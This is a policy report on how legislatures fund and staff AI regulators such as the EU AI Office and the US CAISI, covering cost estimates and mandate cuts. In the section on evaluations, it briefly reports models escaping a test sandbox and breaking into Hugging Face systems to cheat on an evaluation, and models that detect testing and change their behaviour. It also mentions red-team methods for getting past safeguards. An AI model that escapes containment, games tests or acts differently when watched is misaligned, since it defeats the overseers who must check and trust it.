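# How legislatures shape the in-house technical capacity of new technology regulators

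## What technical capacity is and how a law creates it

In-house technical capacity is what a regulator's own employees can test, reproduce and judge without relying on the regulated firm or a contractor. A regulator of a new technology needs legal power to obtain information from firms, and it also needs employees who can understand that information. The legislature grants the power in the statute, but it provides for the employees through budget lines, pay scales and hiring rules, many of which are in other laws.

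Giving a regulator the same access to an AI model as the developer's engineers is of little use unless the regulator has staff who can work at that level. The European Union has given the European Commission broad powers of access but few people to use them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model's source code, the computers that host it and its weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. The access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, and the Commission may make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people.

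This report refers often to three public bodies. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and has no regulatory powers. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026.

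### Headcount, budget and legal power

Politicians often measure capacity by headcount. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He was comparing over 150 staff at the British institute with around 30 AI Office staff working on the AI Act. Such totals mix occupations, but only technical staff, meaning employees whose main work is engineering, science or data analysis, can run a test. In a reply to Parliament, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Commission counted more than 140 people in the Office but only a little over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The rest of the Office includes lawyers, economists and policy analysts, and some of its units promote AI rather than regulate it. Adding fifty people to those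 posts would raise the headcount by more than a third without increasing the Office's ability to run tests.

A regulator can also receive money without gaining technical capacity. The EU has put out a €9 million tender for outside firms to evaluate models, which Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* describes as a promising tool. The tender buys test results, but the skill that produced them stays with the contractor, and the regulator still needs someone to specify the work and notice when it is poor. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues more generally that a public institution that buys digital systems but cannot check suppliers' claims has already lost the ability to govern a system by the time it is deployed.

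The same work uses Basel II, the international capital rules for banks that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of legal power without capacity. Banks had to disclose their internal risk models and demonstrate compliance. Supervisors received the models but lacked the technical ability to assess whether they did what the banks claimed. The example shows that a company can fully meet a disclosure duty while the regulator learns very little. It is brief, and it does not establish that better-staffed supervisors would have prevented the crisis.

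AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It tests frontier models but cannot compel developers to provide them.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores an oversight body's legal authority separately from its resources and expertise. The top mark for resources requires guaranteed long-term funding reserved for the body, specified kinds of high-level expertise, and plans to recruit, keep and train people. Drafters could use these requirements as a checklist. But the framework grades the commitments in a policy, so a law could earn the top mark even if all the body's posts were vacant.

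### What evaluating a frontier AI system involves

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold.

Testers start by choosing a danger and building tasks that stand in for it. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For hacking, the testers might build a simulated company network, give the model a command line and a goal, and write software that checks whether it got in. This takes programmers and people who have attacked real networks and know which steps are hard. In biology, nobody can safely let the model attempt the real thing, so specialists write substitute tasks and grade the answers.

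The testers must also keep the model contained. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation, as Stan reported. A regulator that runs its own tests needs security engineers to prevent similar escapes.

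An inexperienced team is probably most likely to go wrong in elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or because the tester wrote poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped too early. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of intrusion attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. A team that makes only ten attempts will usually see no success and report that the model cannot do the task, while an attacker who makes a hundred would probably succeed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites AISI research in which larger evaluation budgets revealed higher success rates on cyber tasks. It adds that the AI Act gives no clear guidance on how the AI Office is to obtain the computing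 power for such tests, whereas AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

Elicitation is harder still when models detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models do this and that full access to weights and training logs does not resolve the problem. Testers therefore read records of what the model did instead of trusting the score, and may need researchers who can examine the model's internal activity while it works. The EU rules allow for such examination, since the Commission may ask to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

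Testing a model's safeguards is different from measuring its capabilities. Developers screen inputs and outputs, watch accounts for misuse, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators try to get past these defences, for instance by disguising a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. They want the product as sold for these tests, because they are checking what the public can get from it, but they want a version with the safeguards off when measuring what the model can do.

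A regulator may spend most of its time judging evidence that developers produced. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe, a developer of one of the most powerful models supplies a report on its evaluations and safeguards by the time the model reaches the market. A competent reader asks which version the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed and what tools the model had, and then repeats part of the work. Someone who has never run such a test will struggle to see what is missing from the report. The regulator must also defend its own findings. Before the Commission can impose a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings and may engage outside technical experts to examine the file. The Office would struggle to defend a result that it cannot reproduce.

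Specialists disagree about how much technical capacity a regulator needs, and some doubt that governments should attempt much of this work themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should do most of the auditing because most governments have persistent trouble building and keeping the expertise at scale. It also argues that purely private auditing would be inadequate, because audits without public oversight could become a show of compliance. Even under this approach, the public body needs people who can tell a serious audit from a weak one.

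### From bill to working agency

The limits on a regulator's technical capacity accumulate over seven stages, and the people who negotiate the bill control only the early stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Sponsors and drafters | Tasks, powers, and whether the body must exist if no money comes |
| Committee amendments | Committee members | Sums named in the bill; additions to the mandate and cuts from it |
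| Enactment | The full legislature | Final mandate, start dates, any exceptions from hiring and pay rules |
| Appropriation | Budget legislators | Money for the year |
| Pay classification | Personnel authorities | The salary each post can carry |
| Recruitment | The agency, its political superiors and the applicants | Which skills arrive, and when |
| First case | The agency's staff and the firm | Whether anyone tests anything |

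The mandate is the set of tasks and legal powers that a statute gives a regulator. A short phrase in a bill can weaken it from the start. H.R. 8516, a US bill available on Bill Sponsor, orders the director of NIST to establish CAISI "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the duty has no effect without funding. The House Science Committee's substitute text for another bill, H.R. 9363, opens by giving the Secretary of Commerce a deadline of 60 days after enactment, which is firmer but also provides no money.

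In June 2026, committee members approved H.R. 9363 by 29–0 and put off possible changes to the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* backed amendments to raise the funding and suggested that it should perhaps go higher than they proposed. The members all agreed that the centre should exist but left its size open, so a unanimous vote is poor evidence of the resources an agency will have.

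The figure in such a bill is an authorized sum. In US practice, an authorization is a law that permits a programme and names a sum that may be spent on it, but provides no money. A later law, called an appropriation, provides the money, usually for one year. CAISI's money comes from the annual act covering commerce, justice and science, which funds NIST along with many larger bureaus, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) explains. An agency can receive only a fraction of its authorized sum. It can also operate with no authorization of its own, as CAISI was doing when the committee voted.

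The wording of funding directions matters as much as the wording of the bill. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the CAISI expansion and still follow the wording. For 2027 the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*. CAISI's increase would be easy to lose in the next budget round if NIST's overall laboratory budget is shrinking.

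The EU has no such two-step procedure, but its budget constrained the AI Office even earlier. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission had not counted on additional financing for the Office in the Union's 2021–2027 budget plan. The Commission planned on about 100 staff, including 20 moved from elsewhere in the Commission. The budget period had begun three years before the AI Act entered into force, so negotiators could not have lifted that limit by improving the Act's text.

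Personnel rules assign each post a grade, and each grade has a pay cap, the highest salary the regulator may offer. A statute can create an exception, for example through pay comparability, which allows or requires an agency to match the salaries at named agencies that pay more. Without an exception, a new body inherits the general public pay scale. The AI Office inherited that scale, and Gardhouse and colleagues found that it paid less than AISI for senior technical posts.

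An agency that exists on paper still has to recruit its staff. In May 2025, less than three months before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser despite dozens of applications (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). Gardhouse and colleagues point to slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. At CAISI, officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his successor resigned a few months later, and in November the centre still had no permanent head (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). A staffing clause in a statute would not have prevented this, but a fixed term for the director might have.

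The AI Office opened its first formal inquiries, which were requests for information, on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It began with requests because of how the Act is written. Article 92 (current text published by the European Commission) allows the Office to evaluate a model for compliance where the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. In a compliance case, someone at the Office must therefore first recognize that a developer's documents do not settle the question. An office without that skill may never use evaluation, its strongest power, and outsiders could easily mistake its inaction for satisfaction with the developer's answers.

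### What earlier agencies can show

Public bodies for advanced AI are too new to have much of a record, so a drafter has to look at older regulators: data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, and the supervisors of banks and telecoms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses case studies from the founding of the internet to argue that early design choices can shape technology and policy for a long time. The cases make this claim plausible, but they cannot show how much of a regulator's later condition came from its founding statute.

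One reason it is hard to tell whether a staffing clause builds capacity is that legislatures do not adopt such clauses at random. A parliament that worries about a technology may write a strong staffing clause and also vote generous budgets every year. The regulator then has plenty of engineers, and the clause looks effective even if it did nothing. A legislature may also add a staffing guarantee because the agency is already starved of resources, which can make the guarantee look ineffective even if it helps. There are too few cases to sort out these effects statistically, since few countries create such agencies and each does so rarely. Rost's comparison of six AI governance arrangements has the same problem. Oversight looks weaker where the AI is more capable, but those arrangements also tend to have weaker designs, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

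The work also differs. Data protection staff spend much of their time on complaints and on how organizations handle records, while telecom engineers measure networks and radio signals against published standards. An AI evaluator has few settled standards and a subject that changes within months. Bank supervisors who review a bank's own risk models do work more like AI evaluation, because they too must judge a complicated model that the regulated firm built and understands better than they do. Some lessons from these regulators apply to AI better than others. Evidence on pay should apply fairly well, because a pay cap deters any specialist who can earn far more elsewhere. But the number of engineers a telecom regulator needs is almost no help in estimating how many an AI regulator needs.

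An informative comparison would pair an agency that had a single rule changed, such as by an exemption from the public pay scale, with a sister agency that hires from the same labour market and kept the old rule. The change should come before the effect and be made for reasons unrelated to how well the agency was already hiring. The outcome should be measured by tests run, company figures reproduced and errors found, because filled posts only measure headcount. Few historical episodes meet all of these conditions. Where none does, the most useful evidence comes from agencies that lost their engineers despite having the legal guarantee, or kept their engineers without it.

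## Estimating the staff and money the work requires

A legislature can estimate a new regulator's size from the tasks in the bill. This takes longer than copying another agency's size or splitting the difference between two proposals, but it shows what work the regulator could no longer do after each cut. The drafter lists the tasks the bill gives the regulator, estimates how much work each one creates every year, and converts that work into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is a year of full-time work, done by one person or shared among part-timers. Finally, the drafter adds support staff, computing, outside contracts and overheads.

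Most of the guesswork is in converting the work to FTEs. Suppose a law orders the regulator to test every new frontier model for cyber, biological and chemical risks. If twelve models a year qualify and each risk takes eight person-weeks per model, the testing takes 288 person-weeks. An employee has perhaps 44 working weeks in a year after leave and training, so this duty needs about 6.5 FTEs. Staff must also build and update the tests, and that work depends more on the number of risks than on the number of models. Because the law requires the regulator to test every new model, the workload grows with the market. If the law only gave it the power to test, the regulator could choose as many models as its staff can handle.

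### The Institute for Progress estimate for CAISI

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a detailed estimate of the staff and money CAISI needs. No statute set out CAISI's tasks, so the institute took them from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and an announcement by the Commerce Secretary. The plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require them, so an administration could drop some of them without asking Congress.

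The institute grouped the tasks into four workstreams. Developing evaluations and standards is the largest, at $24.6 million a year. Monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations costs $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and international standards bodies costs $10.2 million, and bringing frontier AI expertise into government costs $3.5 million.

It then estimated the cost of two versions of the centre. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run its core evaluations on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with intelligence agencies and could hold industry meetings only twice a year. An equipped CAISI, at $84 million, would carry out every task in the plan.

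The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone, which was the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The institute multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, giving about $351,000 per person. It adds 10% for further overhead, then takes 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. The four workstreams can be put through the same steps:

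| Step | Added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Four workstreams | | $52.0 million |
| Overhead, 10% | $5.2 million | $57.2 million |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of $57.2 million | $5.7 million | $62.9 million |
| Computing, 8% of $57.2 million | $4.6 million | $67.5 million |
| Support staff, one for every 10 to 6 technical staff | $6.7–11.2 million | $74.2–78.7 million |
| Published total | | $84 million |

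The published support ratios do not fully explain the remaining $16.5 million. At $351,000 per person, the workstreams employ about 148 people. Adding one support post for every six of them brings in 25 more people, but the total is still more than $5 million short of $84 million. Reaching that figure takes about 36 additional people instead of 25, or one for every four. The institute lists leadership and briefing staff among the additions and may have counted some of them outside the ratio. Its published spreadsheet of individual costs is worth checking for the difference before using the $84 million figure in a negotiation.

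Each employee costs about $456,000 a year, including overhead, contracts and computing. A negotiator can divide any proposed budget by that figure to estimate how many people it would fund. The table below does this, then repeats the calculation with one employee in five on a much higher, illustrative salary of $500,000 or $1 million.

| Annual budget | Everyone at $195,200 | One in five at $500,000 | One in five at $1 million |
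|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 people | 17 | 12 |
| $20 million | 44 | 33 | 24 |
| $26 million | 57 | 43 | 31 |
| $84 million | 184 | 140 | 101 |

The columns with higher salaries somewhat overstate the loss of staff, because the model raises rent and equipment costs along with pay. If only salary and benefits rose, $84 million would support about 156 people with a fifth of them at $500,000, and a centre of 184 would need about $99 million. The institute acknowledges that its flat salary is too low for senior researchers and too high for administrators, and that senior staff would need pay above the ordinary federal ceiling. The effect is severe at $10 million, because a team of 17 has to cover several scientific fields and its own management.

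The institute took its multiplier of 1.8 from the ratio of internal running costs to salaries at NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* allows a rough check. In 2025, the programme that contains NIST's work on AI, quantum science and biotechnology spent about $1.72 on internal operations, excluding contracts and grants, for every dollar of pay. That ratio already includes equipment, supplies and travel, so the further 10% for overhead may count some costs twice. Without the extra 10%, the total would fall to about $76 million.

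Even the $84 million centre would rely on others for some testing. The institute assigns few posts to measuring general capabilities, because it thinks developers already do this well, and it expects other departments to help develop the biological, chemical and nuclear tests. A legislature that wants the regulator to independently check developers' general capability results would have to add staff to the estimate.

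### CAISI's current money and the request for 2027

The institute put CAISI's funding at about $15 million in fiscal 2026. About $10 million came from the annual appropriation. The other $5 million was half of a two-year award, covering 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for updates to federal computer systems.

The award is in effect a loan, because agencies must usually repay the fund in full over five years (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*). By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of the money and had already repaid 20%, but Egan and her co-authors could not establish which NIST account those repayments came from. If the repayments come out of CAISI's own appropriation, at $2 million a year, the centre will have money for about four fewer posts at the institute's rates.

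For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million for CAISI, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the same total. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work as part of CAISI's increase. Part of the increase would only replace the loan, which was due to run out in 2026, so CAISI would have about $12 million more than the $15 million it had that year.

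The administration's request is close to the cost of the institute's limited centre, and it was prepared before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The institute says those models are significantly more capable of carrying out large cyberattacks without human help.

NIST's submission is useful to a drafter because it lists the posts the increase would pay for. Of the 34 posts, 29 are technical, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. The other five are for management and administration, or roughly one for every six technical posts.

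The 34 posts count as only 25 FTEs in the first year because NIST assumes it will lose a quarter of the working time while filling them. A legislature that expects a full team on the day the law takes effect would have to fund recruitment well before then.

NIST's plan and the institute's model fund nearly the same number of people but divide the money differently. At the institute's rates, $16 million would pay for 35 people. NIST's average salary for the new posts is about $146,000, a quarter below the institute's $195,200, but NIST spends far more on other things. Salaries and benefits take up only about a third of the increase, while research contracts, other outside services, equipment, communications and utilities take up more than half. If NIST had to pay the institute's figure to fill the posts, it would need to cut those other items or hire fewer people.

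The submission also sets a target for testing reports on frontier models. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five by 2029 without it. The $16 million increase works out to $4 million per extra report in the first year, although it also pays for research and for building reusable tests. Because the target only counts publications, the centre could meet it with shallow tests. A better target would also specify the risks each report must cover and the amount of effort behind each test.

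Other sources of money are less suited to paying permanent staff. The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST could move funds from its other laboratory work, or that Commerce could draw on a fund for non-recurring expenses. That fund supports one-time investments and short surges, so it would suit buying equipment. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it employees, but the institute judges that these two measures would not be enough even for the limited centre.

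### Contracts and secure computing

Egan and her co-authors, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated a lower total, $59.2 million, with a different mix of spending. They assume 100 employees at $342,000 each, including benefits and overhead. Thirty-five would specialize in particular threats, with ten each for cyber, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and five for other foreign risks. Another 20 would be general evaluators and AI scientists, and ten would work on information security. The remaining 35 would cover leadership, liaison, operations, law and other work.

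Their $59.2 million plan sets aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. On the Institute for Progress' assumptions, the same sum would pay for about 130 people, about 30 more than under their plan, and leave only about $5 million for contracts. A budget total alone would not show a committee this difference in in-house capacity.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization, has proposed an expanded centre called CAISI+. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, its proposal, estimates that the centre would need 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus a one-off $155 million to $275 million to set up.

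The FAS proposal calls for a highly secure computing facility, because some tests need the model's weights and holding a frontier model's weights makes a regulator a target for foreign intelligence services. The cluster could be small: FAS cites an estimate of 128 to 512 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, compared with the 16,000 used to train one large Meta model. Protecting it is the expensive part, because FAS expects that existing data centres would not withstand an attack by a hostile state. FAS concludes that the centre could not safely host a model's weights without such a facility.

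In the Institute for Progress' model, computing accounts for about $5.7 million of the $84 million, which could pay for many tests but not for a facility on the scale FAS envisions. A law that gives the regulator access to weights should therefore come with a separate capital budget or specify that testing will happen on the developer's computers. Testing there costs less and lowers the risk of theft, but it leaves the regulator dependent on a setup the developer controls.

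### The European figure

The EU debate has produced a staffing estimate but no public cost estimate. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* that Pour Demain, a European think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also found, according to Christoph, that the AI Office's planned staffing and budget look inadequate for its enforcement work. Christoph gives no task list or workload behind the 160, so a negotiator relying on this account could not tell which duties 120 people would leave undone, and could not easily defend 160 against a lower number.

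The figure of 160 posts is about four times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit, which Pisonero Hernández reported had a little over 40 people. It is also close to the 184 people in the equipped CAISI, but the two bodies would do different work. The AI Office enforces a law, which can mean negotiating binding commitments with a developer or requiring it to withdraw a model from the market. Lawyers and investigators do much of this work, and CAISI does none of it. If legal and investigative work took 40% of the 160 posts, 96 would remain for technical staff.

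Changes to the Office's duties make a fixed staffing target harder to judge. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI in very large online platforms. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to hire 53 more people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out AI systems under supervision. Those posts would come with new tasks, so they should not count towards the target of 160 people supervising general-purpose models.

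Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, asked for over 200 staff in 2025 to implement the whole AI Act. Pour Demain's lower figure for 2030 covers only part of the Act, so the two do not conflict.

### How the estimates could be wrong

Think tanks that want larger public bodies made most of these estimates, so they had a reason to include every task and to describe the cheaper option as inadequate. The Institute for Progress calls $84 million a minimum in its summary and a maximum in its appendix. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, also from the Institute for Progress, repeats the figure as a minimum but adds no independent support. NIST had to fit its request into a budget that cut most of its other programmes, so its figure of 34 posts may reflect what the administration would allow more than what the work needs.

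The institute's use of a flat salary probably underestimates the cost of senior researchers, while its overhead figure may be too high. The number of staff needed is more uncertain than either. To set staffing levels, the institute spoke to members of leading evaluation organizations and compared its results with peer bodies such as AISI. It does not say how many hours one evaluation takes, so its headcount is hard to check, unlike its prices.

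Peer bodies are a weak guide to what the work requires because their size, like that of Britain's AISI, reflects what politicians were willing to fund. The comparison also varies widely with how it is scaled. The institute calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget as the UK does, its centre would receive $850 million a year, ten times the institute's own estimate. Testing a model takes the same effort in either country, so there is little reason to scale the cost by the size of the government's budget.

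Workload grows with each model release, but not all costs grow equally. If twice as many models needed testing and the whole monitoring workstream doubled, the $84 million would rise to about $102 million. This is an upper limit, because some of that workstream is research on foreign AI, which does not depend on the number of releases. The institute expects test suites to run for many years before they need major updates, so that staff can move from building tests to running them. This looks optimistic, because models have been improving within months, and a test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is more dangerous.

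Evaluators now read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a task properly, found a shortcut or failed because the question was flawed. AI tools could do much of the first reading. If such tools halved the labour of both building and running evaluations, the estimate would fall to about $59 million. Some of the saving would go on computing, since cheaper labour makes it practical to give each model more attempts. Staff would also have to check the tools' work, particularly if those tools came from a company whose models the regulator was testing.

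These changes could move the total by tens of millions of dollars in either direction within one budget cycle, so a fixed headcount in a statute would soon be out of date. A bill could instead require the regulator to publish each year how many models it tested, how many person-weeks it spent on each, and which tests it had to leave out. Legislators could then redo the estimate with these figures instead of the think tanks' assumptions.

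## Setting the mandate, and what is lost when it is cut

A staffing estimate starts from the tasks in a bill, but legislators often change those tasks in the last weeks of negotiation. In a mandate cut, they remove or narrow a task, a power or the regulator itself during these negotiations. Some cuts make a regulator easier to staff, while others leave it with duties that nobody can carry out or experts who have little reason to stay.

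### Why bargaining produces weak agencies

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, argued that agencies come out weak because their opponents help to design them. A US bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, so a group that cannot defeat it can often still delay it. Supporters then win the group's consent by making concessions on how the agency will work. Moe writes in *The politics of bureaucratic structure* (1989) that opponents "want structures that work against effective performance", and that they want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency later. Few voters follow how an agency is structured, so a sponsor can concede a slower regulator to the firms it will oversee and still announce a new agency.

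The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972, is one of Moe's cases. Before writing a safety standard, it had to invite outside groups, including trade associations, to offer to write the standard themselves, so the commission could hire good engineers and still be unable to start from their work.

Supporters do some of the damage too. They expect to lose power one day, so they try to protect the agency from the next government by writing detailed procedures into the statute and limiting the number of political appointees. Moe concludes that the winners choose designs they would "never favor on technical grounds alone". A law on AI could do this by listing the exact tests a regulator must run. The list would stop a hostile director from dropping the tests, but it would also require staff to keep running them after newer models had made them outdated.

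Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave a more favourable account of procedure in a 1987 article. Legislators have neither the time nor the knowledge to check an agency's decisions one by one, and the agency may drift from the bargain behind the law. They can use procedural rules to replace some of that checking. When an agency must publish draft rules, affected groups learn of them early enough to complain, and rules on evidence and the burden of proof favour the groups the law was meant to help. Moe argues against this account in *The politics of structural choice* (1990).

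The same clause can serve either purpose. Brazil's data protection authority must hold a public consultation, a hearing and an impact analysis before it issues any rule. This gives firms and citizens a fair chance to object, but it also takes up a lot of staff time at a small authority. A negotiator who accepts such a clause should estimate how many full-time-equivalent staff it will require, as for any other task, and ask for those posts.

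### How a cut affects expertise

Removing a power can weaken an agency's expertise even if the budget stays the same. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2007) presents a formal model of when officials become experts. The legislature decides how much discretion to give an official, who then decides whether to invest in learning how policies will turn out and may later leave for a better-paid job outside. Officials who care only about material rewards never invest in expertise, because in the model it brings them no extra pay. Those who care about policy invest only if they expect to use what they learn.

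Suppose, as a simplified example, that learning to judge developers' safety evidence takes an engineer effort worth 11 units. Using the knowledge in real decisions is worth 7 units a year to her, and staying for a second year costs her 1 unit in lost pay. If she can influence decisions and her job is secure, she gains 7 + 7 − 1 = 13 units over two years, which is more than the effort of learning. If she has only an even chance of keeping her job for the second year, she expects 7 + ½ × 6 = 10 units, which is less. If a late amendment takes away the agency's influence over the decisions, the knowledge is worth nothing to her, even if her job is secure.

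The model has two kinds of outcome. In one, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", nobody invests in expertise, everybody leaves early and the agency carries out routine instructions. In the other, the officials who care about policy become experts and stay, but they use their discretion to move policy towards their own views. Critics who fear that AI safety researchers will bring their own agenda into a regulator therefore have a real concern. In the model, a legislature cannot get expertise without accepting some of this bias.

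The result applies only to skills that are worth more inside government than outside. Gailmard and Patty say that the wider labour market rewards general, portable skills. Machine learning is highly portable, so an AI regulator will mostly have to use pay to attract people with that skill. But its staff also learn things that other employers value less, such as how the agency's own tests behave, where a developer's past reports lacked detail, and how to turn a technical finding into a legal case. Cutting the agency's powers should do most harm to this second kind of knowledge. In the model, discretion also includes influence over policy in general. This may explain how AISI can employ skilled testers without any regulatory powers, since their findings can still change what ministers and developers do.

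A second formal result, from Huber and McCarty's (2004) *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform*, is that politicians with a low-capacity bureaucracy are trapped, because they have little incentive to reform it or the courts and other institutions that good policy depends on.

The following illustration uses numbers from *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, a related chapter by Huber and McCarty. Officials aim at a target and miss it by a random amount, up to some maximum error in either direction. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between policy and its goal, and the random error alone adds an expected loss of one sixth of the maximum error squared. Suppose existing policy is 3 units from the legislature's goal, a loss of 9, and the agency aims straight at the goal.

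| Maximum error | Expected loss if the agency acts | Better than existing policy (loss of 9)? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24.0 | No |
| 10 | 16.7 | No |
| 6 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.7 | Yes |

Reducing the maximum error from 12 to 10 improves the agency, but the legislature would not use it in either case, so the politicians who paid for the reform gain nothing. Reducing the error from 6 to 4 lowers the expected loss by 3.3 units, and those politicians get the full benefit. A very weak regulator therefore needs a single large improvement before any politician benefits.

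Huber and McCarty argue that officials who often miss their target have less reason to try to comply, because they will sometimes be penalized even when they do try. Where penalties are fairly small, doubling the maximum error halves how far a penalty can move officials from the action they prefer. Legislators must then give a weak agency more latitude than a strong one, which makes a new law less attractive to them.

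In both models the legislature moves first and the agency responds. Daniel Carpenter's history *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), which covers the US Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior in the decades around 1900, offers a counterexample. Officials at Agriculture and the Post Office built reputations for competence and made allies among farmers, professional bodies and reform groups in both parties. As Huber and McCarty summarize the argument, agencies with such reputations had much more room to start programmes without the legislature's explicit approval. For example, the chemist Harvey Wiley spent years at Agriculture testing food additives and campaigning with women's clubs before Congress passed the food and drug law of 1906. The Department of the Interior never gained comparable autonomy.

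A poor founding statute does not determine an agency's future. But the officials Carpenter studied had long careers, and Wiley had a laboratory and chemists before he had much of a reputation. A new AI regulator can overcome a poor statute in the same way only if it starts with enough technical staff to produce work that outsiders respect.

### Four kinds of cut

Mandate cuts differ in what they remove and in how easily a later legislature can put it back.

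| Cut | How it appears in the text | Effect on technical capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The body is removed | The chapter creating the regulator disappears, and existing offices take over some of its tasks | Specialists have no dedicated employer |
| A power is removed | The right to inspect, order, fine or suspend disappears | Staff can find a problem but cannot act on it |
| Firms are exempted | A size threshold rises, or a sector gets an exception | The workload falls, but staff never see some systems |
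| The task stays without posts | The law forbids new spending or leaves staffing to later decisions | Borrowed staff do the work, or nobody does |

Legislators can't easily hide the removal of a body, and supporters of the law can campaign to reverse it. Anyone who compares two versions of a bill can also see the loss of a power. H.R. 9363, for example, bars CAISI from regulating.

An exemption can be sensible if it is based on risk. Legislators usually base exemptions on revenue or headcount, which are easy to check, but a company with little revenue can train a dangerous model. If that company is exempt, the regulator loses both the right to enforce against it and the chance for staff to learn from its systems.

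A cut is easiest to overlook when the regulator keeps a task but gets no posts to carry it out, because the duties and powers in the final law look complete. Legislators who voted for the law can say that the regulator has everything it asked for. The missing posts show up only in budget tables and staffing decrees, months or years later.

### Brazil's data protection authority

Brazil made three of these four cuts to one regulator. On 14 August 2018 President Michel Temer signed the general data protection law (LGPD) but vetoed the articles that created an authority to enforce it (IRIS, *The presidential vetoes of LGPD*). In its list of reasons, *PLC 53/18* (2018), the government defended this veto on constitutional grounds. Only the president may propose a law that creates a federal body, and Congress had added this one to the bill itself.

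The same veto removed the power to suspend or prohibit a firm's data processing, because the central bank, the finance ministry and other departments argued that a suspension could make essential databases unusable and harm the stability of the financial system.

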